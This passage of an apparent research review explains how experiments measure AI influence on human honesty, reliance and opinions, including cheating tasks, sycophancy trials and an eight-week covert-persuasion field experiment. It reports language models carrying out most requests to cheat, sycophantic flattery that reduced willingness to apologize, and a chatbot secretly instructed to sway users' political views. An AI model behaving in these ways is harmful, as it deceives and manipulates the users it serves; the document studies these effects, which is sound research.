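Researchers could run the same trial twice, once with imaginary products and once with cheap real ones that participants pay for from a bonus. If the same AI causes more bad choices in both versions, the imaginary version is a reasonable substitute for the real one when comparing AIs, even if its percentages are too high.

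### Cheating on a die roll

Cheating tasks let researchers observe real wrongdoing that does very little damage. In the standard version, the participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher numbers earn more money. The researchers can't tell who lied, but they know that honest reports would average about 3.5 and that about one in six would be a six.

If everyone who rolls a six reports it, the share of the other participants who falsely report a six is:

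(s − 1/6) / (5/6)

Here s is the share of people who report a 6. This formula misses smaller lies, such as reporting a 4 after rolling a 1.

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) used this task to test whether AI advice makes people less honest. Its 1,817 participants could earn from 50p for reporting a one to £3 for reporting a six, but only a random 10% were paid. Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. Some texts came from people and others from GPT-J, a small open language model from 2021.

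| Advice (source not revealed) | Average report | Reported sixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% |
| AI encourages honesty | 4.01 | 21.9% |
| AI encourages lying | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| Person encourages lying | 4.59 | 38.9% |

By the formula, about 5% of people who hadn't rolled a six falsely reported one when they got no advice, compared with 19% after the AI encouraged lying. The AI's advice to be honest had no detectable effect. The advice to lie still influenced people who were told that an AI had written it, and their reports averaged 4.62.

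Leib and colleagues suggest that the advice helps people justify something they were already tempted to do. Participants who read advice to lie rated lying as more acceptable and more common than did those who read advice to be honest. They gave these ratings after making their reports, so they may also have been excusing what they had just done.

People who lie about die rolls are also more likely to travel without a ticket or miss work without a reason. But this correlation between people doesn't show that an AI that increases lying about dice would also increase fare-dodging, where the person could be caught and fined.

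### Asking an AI to cheat

AI can also affect honesty by doing the cheating for someone. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls, either personally or through a simple computer program. Each roll paid 1 to 6 cents. The rolls appeared on screen, so the researchers could identify every lie, but people tend to be more honest when they have less privacy.

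| How people reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported each number themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules telling the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who turns a dial toward profit can avoid thinking about the false reports that will follow.

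Part of the difference may come from how the researchers defined honesty. Only the last of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, compared with 33% for people choosing at random among three sets of examples. But the main result also held when the researchers analyzed the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so the order of the methods is better established than the exact percentages.

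In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no significant difference between the two kinds of agent. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Across this task and a similar one about taxes, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money.

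The model figures come from an output-only test, and those models are old by late 2026. The human behavior measured here is what participants asked for and whether the human agents agreed to do it.

Dishonesty in the tax task did small but real harm to a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then an agent declared their income for them. The Red Cross received 35% of the declared amount, so every undeclared dollar cost it 35 cents. On average, people intended AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for human agents. This difference was statistically significant but small.

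### Flattering advice and willingness to apologize

Some harmful conduct, such as refusing to apologize to a friend, is hard to turn into a task with money. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead measured what people said they intended to do. In three experiments, 2,405 Americans received either sycophantic AI responses, which agree with or flatter the user too much, or non-sycophantic ones about a conflict with another person.

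In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single AI-written reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past in a live chat. They then rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior.

Sycophantic replies reduced this willingness by 28% and 21% in the imaginary conflicts and by 10% in the real ones, relative to the other group's average rating. The 28% was a drop of 1.45 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the 10% was a drop of 0.49, according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

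People may have been less affected in the real conflicts because they knew the other person and had already made up their minds. But the experiments also differed in format, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism. In the imaginary conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with the community that the user was wrong. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than flattery making them less willing.

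The result is also harder to call harmful when the conflict is real. In the imaginary cases, the researchers could use the community's verdict to judge who should apologize. In the live chats, they had only the participant's side of the story, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

These ratings don't measure whether anyone apologized. Researchers could ask participants a few weeks later whether they had contacted the other person, or invite them to write and send a message after the chat. But bad advice could then also harm the friend or relative, who never agreed to take part. Cheng and colleagues used relatively minor conflicts to limit distress, and researchers measuring real apologies would have even more reason to do so.

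## Measuring reliance on AI advice in decisions

Reliance is how closely a person's decision follows the AI's advice. Many decisions have a right answer, such as a diagnosis or a tax bill, so researchers can measure both whether people followed the advice and whether they should have.

### Answer, advice, second answer

In the standard task, known as the judge-advisor system, a participant answers a question, sees some advice, and answers again. Suppose someone guesses that a city has 40 bus routes. The AI says 60, and the person changes the answer to 55. The weight of advice is the share of the distance toward the advice that the person moved:

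weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75

A weight of advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 people, all from studies that predate today's chatbots, and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.48 when the adviser's description suggested good advice and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice.

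The formula fails or misleads in several situations:

- If the advice matches the first answer, the formula divides by zero. Researchers have to drop these cases, even though agreement may have made the person more confident.
- If the advice is very close to the first answer, small changes produce absurd values. Someone who moves from 40 to 45 after advice of 41 gets a weight of 5.
- If the person moves away from the advice, the weight is negative. Researchers usually replace it with zero, which biases the average upward. Suppose two people start at 40, see advice of 60, and then answer 36 and 44 for unrelated reasons. Their weights of −0.2 and 0.2 average zero, but the replacement raises the average to 0.1.
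- If the decision is yes or no, each weight is either 0 or 1, and the average is simply the share of people who switched.

An average can also hide how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% gives it an average weight of 0.3 without compromising. Researchers should therefore show the whole distribution of weights. In the paper's experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colors on a screen with a machine's help, and most did compromise.

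A high weight isn't good in itself. If the person and the AI make independent errors and neither is consistently too high or too low, the most accurate weight is:

h² / (h² + a²)

Here h is the person's typical error and a is the AI's. The best weight to give the AI's advice is 0.5 if the person and the AI are equally accurate, and 0.8 if the AI's typical error is half the person's. An average weight of 0.39 would be too low for the more accurate AI and too high for a very inaccurate one.

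### Showing the advice at once

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI. Twenty asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, and four showed the advice immediately (some used both designs). Asking first lets researchers see who changed their answer, but people rarely write down their own answer before consulting a chatbot in everyday life. Answering first may make participants think harder or defend what they wrote, so this design could underestimate everyday reliance.

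When participants see the AI's advice before giving an answer of their own, researchers can't tell who switched answers because of it. Counting how often participants agree with the AI doesn't help much, because they might have reached the same answer alone. Researchers can instead randomly assign participants to receive no advice, correct advice, or wrong advice. If, for example, 60% of people answer a question correctly with no advice, 80% with correct advice, and 45% with wrong advice, then correct advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 15. This comparison doesn't show which individuals the advice affected.

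### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In an invented example, people make 200 yes-or-no decisions and see an AI's advice after their first answer.

| First answer | AI's advice | Decisions | What people do | Correct at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
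| Wrong | Right | 60 | 42 switch, 18 don't | 42 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 22 hold firm, 18 switch | 22 |
| Right | Right | 80 | All keep their answer | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | All keep their answer | 0 |

Accuracy rises from 60% (120 of 200) to 72% (144 of 200). The AI alone would have scored 70%.

When people were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 70% of the time (42 of 60). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 55% of the time (22 of 40). *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes these two measures, which researchers call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The remaining 30% and 45% are the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, respectively.

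The switching rate alone hides all this. People disagreed with the AI 100 times and switched 60 times, a rate of 60%. Other groups could have the same rate and very different results:

| Group | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Switching rate | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always knows who is right | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 90% |
| The example above | 42 of 60 | 18 of 40 | 60% | 72% |
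| Switches at random | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 66% |
| Follows all the wrong advice | 20 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60% | 50% |

A better single measure is the accuracy of final answers in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes this among its measures. In the example, it is 64%, because 64 of the 100 disagreements (42 + 22) ended with a correct answer.

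Published rates of over-reliance aren't always comparable. According to Raees and Papangelis, an older definition counts every acceptance of wrong advice, even when the person had already given the same wrong answer. By that definition, over-reliance in the example is 63% (38 of 60) instead of 45%. A paper should therefore state which decisions its rate includes.

### Comparing people with the AI alone

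In the example, people with AI did 2 percentage points better than the AI alone, which researchers call synergy. The evidence for synergy is weak, because people corrected the AI 22 times and wrongly overruled it 18 times. Even if all 200 decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +8 points.

Synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone, has been uncommon in published experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 SD, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 SD (interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options.

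The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI when the AI was stronger. One project in the analysis shows both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

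Most of the AI systems in that analysis were not language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI and found much the same. People with AI did 0.53 SD better than people alone, but 0.35 SD worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. It is also slightly overstated, because whichever scored higher alone may have done so by luck. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

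One exception to the average is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they must have done more than copy its answers.

### Controlling when the advice is wrong

An AI that is right 95% of the time gives wrong advice in only about 10 of 200 decisions, too few to measure over-reliance well. Its errors also tend to fall on hard questions, which people are more likely to get wrong anyway. Researchers can solve both problems by randomly choosing, for each question, which participants get right advice and which get wrong advice.

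NEJM Clinician describes a trial that controlled errors in this way. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, and each worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into one group's advice and gave the other group error-free advice. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, and the group given flawed advice did significantly worse. As in the trial by Sabour and colleagues, this difference combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

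If half of the AI's advice in a study is wrong, participants may notice and stop following it, and the study will then underestimate how often people over-rely on an AI that is usually right. Inserting only a few errors among mostly correct advice is more realistic, though it requires more participants because each one sees fewer errors. The errors should also resemble those the AI makes, since crude invented mistakes are easier to catch.

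### Why trust ratings don't measure reliance

People's answers about how much they trust an AI can be misleading, though they are easier to collect than measurements of their decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* by Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), 240 people ranked three anonymized stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then ranked them again. For half of them, the AI framed its arguments around the participant's demographics and values. This framing raised the share who reconsidered their ranking to 59.2%, from 35.0% in the other half.

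The same people's ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, correctness and intelligence were not detectably higher. A trial of this size could have missed a small rise in trust, but the ratings did not reflect the 24-point difference in behavior. (The researchers chose stocks that had no correct ranking, so the trial measured reliance but not whether it was appropriate.) Ratings can also change when behavior doesn't. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI but relied on it just as much.

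Trust and reliance can also differ because someone may trust an AI in general but reject a particular answer, or distrust it but follow its answer because they have no better idea. Researchers therefore need to measure reliance from people's decisions rather than from trust questionnaires.

### Sycophantic advice in 30 decisions

Sycophantic advice might push people toward more extreme versions of what they already wanted to do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 American adults. Its 30 tasks came from an earlier study, so the researchers could not choose tasks likely to produce a particular result. The tasks included sharing $3 with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and working out a tax bill.

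Each person completed ten tasks. For each one, they read the problem and said which way they were leaning. A random draw then decided what happened before their final decision:

- **No chat.** They decided immediately.
- **Baseline chat.** They talked for two and a half to four minutes with a chatbot designed to behave like ordinary consumer products.
- **More sycophantic chat.** They talked to the same chatbot with an added instruction to help them feel confident in the way they were leaning.

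The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, also chosen at random. Participants began the chat with a prewritten message, which they could edit, that included which way they were leaning.

The study used a within-person design, in which each participant did three or four tasks in each of the three conditions. Generous people therefore made decisions in every condition, which removes much of the chance difference that could arise between separate groups. The risk is carryover, where something learned in one chat affects a later decision made without one. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend in the effect across the ten tasks, which makes strong carryover less likely.

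The researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that without a chat, people who lean toward giving little send the stranger $0.60 on average, and those who lean toward giving a lot send $1.60. If these averages become $0.70 and $1.50 after a chat, the gap shrinks from $1.00 to $0.80. If the AI pushed people toward extremes, the gap would grow.

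| | No chat | Baseline chat | More sycophantic chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's arguments that supported the person's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two sides, in SD | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The baseline chatbot was sycophantic, but it narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD (interval 0.15 to 0.28), or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version left the gap almost unchanged. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom expected the baseline chatbot to widen the gap. The survey had first asked them about sycophancy, which may have influenced their predictions.

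One explanation is that even a flattering AI provides useful information. More than a third of the baseline chatbot's arguments opposed the person's leaning, and the chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 SD in tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. The evidence for these explanations is mostly correlational, unlike the comparison between the three conditions.

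The size of the effect depends partly on how the researchers measured it. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone who wavered could only move toward the other side. When the researchers replaced those decisions with ratings of certainty, the narrowing fell to 0.13 SD. The group without a chat also had less time to think. Longer chats didn't narrow the gap more, but the researchers didn't randomize chat length. In tasks without a right answer, a smaller gap may mean that people moved toward the AI's opinion, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

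The result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that sycophantic replies make people less willing to apologize, because those experiments compared a sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of their two chatbots points the same way, since the more sycophantic one left people closer to where they started. Only a group without AI can show whether an ordinary chatbot makes matters worse than no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks also had little to do with a person's identity or relationships, where flattery may have more influence.

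### Following a chatbot's personal advice

The decisions described so far were made within a single session. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) investigated what people do in the weeks after a conversation with AI. The UK AI Security Institute ran the trial with 2,302 British participants. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies.

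The study randomized three features of the personal-advice chatbot in a factorial design with eight versions. The features were extra safety instructions, an instruction to suggest concrete actions, and access to the participant's personal information. About 95% of participants returned for a second survey two to three weeks later.

In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, which often received advice about hobbies. Access to personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two features made no detectable difference.

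The 75.6% doesn't show how many people changed what they did because of the AI, since the researchers didn't ask what participants already planned to do. Someone who had meant to see a doctor could truthfully report following advice to see one. Counting that person as influenced would be like counting the 80 cases where both were right, in the example of 200 decisions, as successful advice. Some people may also have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. A future trial could record people's plans first, then randomly assign the chatbot to recommend one of two equally sensible actions.

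The trial also provides little evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers blocked potentially harmful advice before participants saw it. Without the filter, 22 people would have received at least one such message.

Immediately after the chat, well-being on a combined score was 0.09 points lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group (interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the second survey, the difference was 0.02 and not distinguishable from zero. Talking about a problem may have lowered people's mood, or talking about hobbies may have raised it. Comparison with a group that had no chat could have separated these explanations and shown whether either conversation helped in the longer run.

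People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. People already motivated to change may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better.

Personalizing a chatbot doesn't always increase reliance on its advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people with personalized chatbots took up 0.35 to 0.41 SD less advice in the first session than people with an ordinary one. Uptake rose in all groups over later sessions, so a single session may not show how much people rely on a product they use regularly.

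### Stakes, feedback and confidence

Raees and Papangelis report that over-reliance on AI advice falls when a correct answer is valuable enough to justify the effort of checking. But in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, more than 60% of people reported following even the advice with the highest stakes. The trial did not randomize the stakes, which a language model rated. People with serious problems may have had more reason to act, which could offset any extra caution. Researchers can test the effect of stakes directly by randomly varying how much they pay for a correct answer.

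Feedback tells participants the right answer after each decision, so they can learn when the AI tends to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had any conditions with such feedback. The table compares people with AI against the better of the two alone:

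| Studies | Difference, in SD (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| No feedback | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The pattern suggests that explanations help when people can find out whether the explanations were any good. However, none of the studies randomized feedback, and the last row rests on only 24 results. Studies with feedback may also have used easier tasks or more reliable AI. People rarely get feedback after every answer outside the laboratory, so a trial that provides it may overestimate how well they would do in ordinary use.

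The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit, on average, from showing people the AI's confidence. Seeing it can help people decide when to follow the AI only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Language models also express confidence in words, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time.

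That study estimated how often people would rely on a confident wrong answer by multiplying the reliance rate by how often each model was confidently wrong. The estimate was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong. If people can spot some of the errors, the true rates are lower.

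### Explanations, friction and warnings

An intervention against over-reliance can make people ignore an AI that is right, as a warning about persuasion can. Suppose a warning halves all switches to the AI's advice in the example of 200 decisions. Over-reliance falls from 45% to 22.5%, but people also reject correct advice more often, and accuracy drops from 72% to 66%. If the warning halved only the switches to wrong advice, accuracy would rise to 76.5%.

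Explanations have had mixed results. *Explain To Decide* describes a study in which they affected how often people accepted correct advice but had no significant effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing unless people can check it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this comparison was between studies, so it can't show that the explanations caused the gains.

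**Friction** makes people do some work before they accept an answer. Raees and Papangelis list two kinds that improved appropriate reliance: prompts that force people to think about the problem themselves, and second opinions.

In an experiment described by McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Liao and Sundar tested the effect of adding friction to an AI health assistant. The assistant gave 477 people false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer, some could choose to click it, and some had none of these. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button.

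People who chose to click may already have been suspicious, so the fairest test compares everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button. Because the chatbot's information was always false, the experiment can't show whether the button also made people doubt true information. The size of any effect on health decisions is also unknown, because the main outcome was how credible people found the chatbot.

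**Warnings** are the easiest option. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) gave 186 medical students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing one, the students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing that the other was correct. Half of them also saw a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

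The result doesn't rule out an effect of the warning. The odds ratio was 1.09, with an interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with a warning could be roughly 8% to 32%. Reliance was also low without the warning, which left little room for a reduction.

Kiyak and colleagues conclude that the students gave the AI too little weight, because their average weight of advice was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research. But the students could only keep or change their diagnosis, while people in the earlier studies could move their estimates partway toward the advised number. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so it isn't clear that switching would have been the better choice, or that the students relied on the AI too little.

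A June 2026 review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, also concluded that warning labels may be a weak safeguard, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026). The review's sources include Kiyak and colleagues' trial, so it isn't independent confirmation. Orchinik and Rand's warning about persuasion worked better, perhaps because it was more specific than a reminder that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The tasks differed too much to show whether the wording was the reason, but researchers could test this by randomizing both warnings within the same decision task.

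## Running a trial over weeks of ordinary use

In most of the trials described so far, researchers paid people to have one conversation on a set topic. In ordinary life, people decide what to ask a chatbot, return to it many times, and can stop whenever they like. To measure a chatbot's influence under those conditions, researchers have to let people use it for weeks.

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues ran such a trial to find out how far a company could shift its users' political opinions by secretly adding an instruction to its chatbot.

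### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The researchers built a platform that resembled ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone version. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. Participants used it for four weeks before the treatment, so that it would be familiar to them. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for another eight weeks:

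- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** The system prompt told the assistant to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, meaning regular payments from the government to everyone.
- **Unmodified assistant (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **One overt conversation (632 people).** Participants used the unmodified assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

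The covert instruction was to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, money or taxes. The assistant could then add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income, had a short chat, and answered the questions again. The overt group chatted about basic income, and the other two groups chatted about an unrelated topic.

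Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069), while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). The covert effect was barely statistically significant in the preregistered one-sided test.

The assistant also had fewer chances to argue than the researchers expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to the platform, and the share rose to 60% by the end. They made these changes in all three groups, which kept the comparison fair, but the topic would have come up less often without them.

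### The effect of assignment and the effect on people reached

The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, averaged over everyone assigned to covert persuasion, including the 40% who never saw basic income mentioned. This is the right figure for predicting what would happen if a company changed its prompt, but it doesn't measure how much the argument affected the people who encountered it.

Comparing those people with the rest of the covert group wouldn't answer that question. People who discuss jobs and money with a chatbot are more likely to encounter the argument, and they may also have different opinions about basic income. Researchers can instead divide the intent-to-treat effect by the amount that assignment raised exposure:

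effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

Velez and colleagues report 0.068, presumably because they divided unrounded numbers. Being in the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation containing an argument for the assigned side. This is less than 60 partly because some mentions of basic income didn't include such an argument.

If only about half the group encountered the argument, and it had no effect on the others, those it reached must have moved about twice as far as the group average. The result is called the complier average causal effect. Compliers are people who encounter the argument if assigned to the covert group and don't encounter it otherwise. Apart from random assignment, the calculation needs two main assumptions:

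- **Exclusion restriction.** Assignment affects opinions only through conversations that argue the assigned side. This fails if mentions that didn't count as arguments also moved people. Dividing by 60 points instead of 51 would give about 0.057 SD.
- **Monotonicity.** Nobody would encounter the argument with the unmodified assistant but miss it with the covert one. This is plausible here, because fewer than 1% of people with the unmodified assistant encountered it at all.

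### Why low exposure does not explain the whole gap

If the covert argument had moved people as much as the overt conversation did, reaching 51% of them would have produced an average effect of about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36). The actual effect was 0.034 SD, about a fifth of that. Low exposure can therefore explain only part of the difference between the covert and overt effects.

Part of the explanation is probably that the covert arguments were short. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in each covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. They also appeared in conversations about other topics. The models could be persuasive. In an earlier test by the researchers with 1,000 people, one conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

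Timing also favored the overt conversation, because its participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, while the covert group might have seen the argument weeks earlier. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation that offered an opening to bring up basic income within 24 hours of the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on people reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. Membership in this subgroup depended on what people chose to talk about, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

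Velez and colleagues had planned another survey after four weeks but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured how long an overt effect lasts in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their chatbot moved opinions on immigration by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and five weeks later the effect was 0.21 points. If the overt effect on basic income faded at the same rate, about 0.2 SD would remain, which is six times the covert effect rather than ten times.

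The overt figure may also include a demand effect, because participants could easily tell that the chat was trying to persuade them and answered the same three questions just before and after it.

The researchers also checked whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to persuade them. The third of the covert group with the highest predictions averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but the effect was no larger in the highest third.

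This test was too imprecise to rule out a benefit from repetition. The estimated change in the effect was −0.003 for each standard deviation increase in predicted openings, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of persuasive conversations, the expected change would be about 0.014, well inside that interval.

### What one-session trials measure

People have to receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Chen and colleagues took this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller and argued that most research on AI persuasion tests only acceptance. A trial that pays people to discuss immigration ensures that everyone receives the message, whereas a campaign has to find people willing to have that conversation.

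Velez and colleagues conclude that one-session trials probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. They also considered that such trials might understate it, because participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot only once. But in their own trial, participants used a familiar chatbot for weeks, and the effect was still small.

The disagreement is partly about which risk matters. The field experiment is better evidence about a company that secretly edits its system prompt, and a one-session trial about a person who asks a biased chatbot for help with a political choice, because that person has already started the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had acknowledged that it was unclear whether people would have long political discussions with AI outside a study.

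Only 0.74% of the conversations on the platform during the eight weeks concerned the midterm elections, but a topic can reach many people even if it comes up in a small share of conversations. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 60% of the group saw it at least once because each person had about 65 conversations.

A campaign could also pay to get people's attention. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They also judged that traditional methods were much easier to scale. These estimates came from simulations and the Claude models of 2024 and early 2025, so the costs may be different now.

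To estimate how much a message influences a whole population, researchers need to know what share of people receive it and how much it affects them. A one-session trial can estimate the effect for the kind of conversation it tests, while field experiments and chat logs can show how many people have such conversations.

### Limits of the field experiment

Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday conversations. They expect smaller effects on polarized issues. Paying people to use the platform also created more opportunities to persuade them.

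Other features of the trial may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The prompt was deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive. The assistant also had more trouble arguing against basic income than for it, and often acknowledged the benefits first. The covert effect was 0.022 SD among people who began as supporters and 0.057 SD among opponents. In the overt conversations, supporters moved further than opponents, so supporters weren't simply harder to persuade.

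Stronger persuasion might drive users away. Even with the restrained prompt, the covert group rated the platform 0.12 SD more biased than people with the unmodified assistant did, and was 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Use did not fall detectably, but participants earned money for ten conversations a week, so the trial can't show whether ordinary users would have left. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more alert to it.

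### Outcomes that take weeks to appear

Loneliness and emotional dependence are unlikely to change much in one conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that first impressions can also be misleading. In the four-week trial, 2,028 British adults used a model whose internal activity had been adjusted to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and showed interest in the user, while the less relationship-seeking ones were cold and formal.

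In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A one-session trial would not have shown this decline. Averaged over the month, people with these versions still reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. They also ended the month more interested in future AI companionship, by a similar amount. The trial found no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

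Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. In a 3×3 factorial design, the researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Weekly surveys measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as compulsive use that interferes with daily life.

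On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused them.

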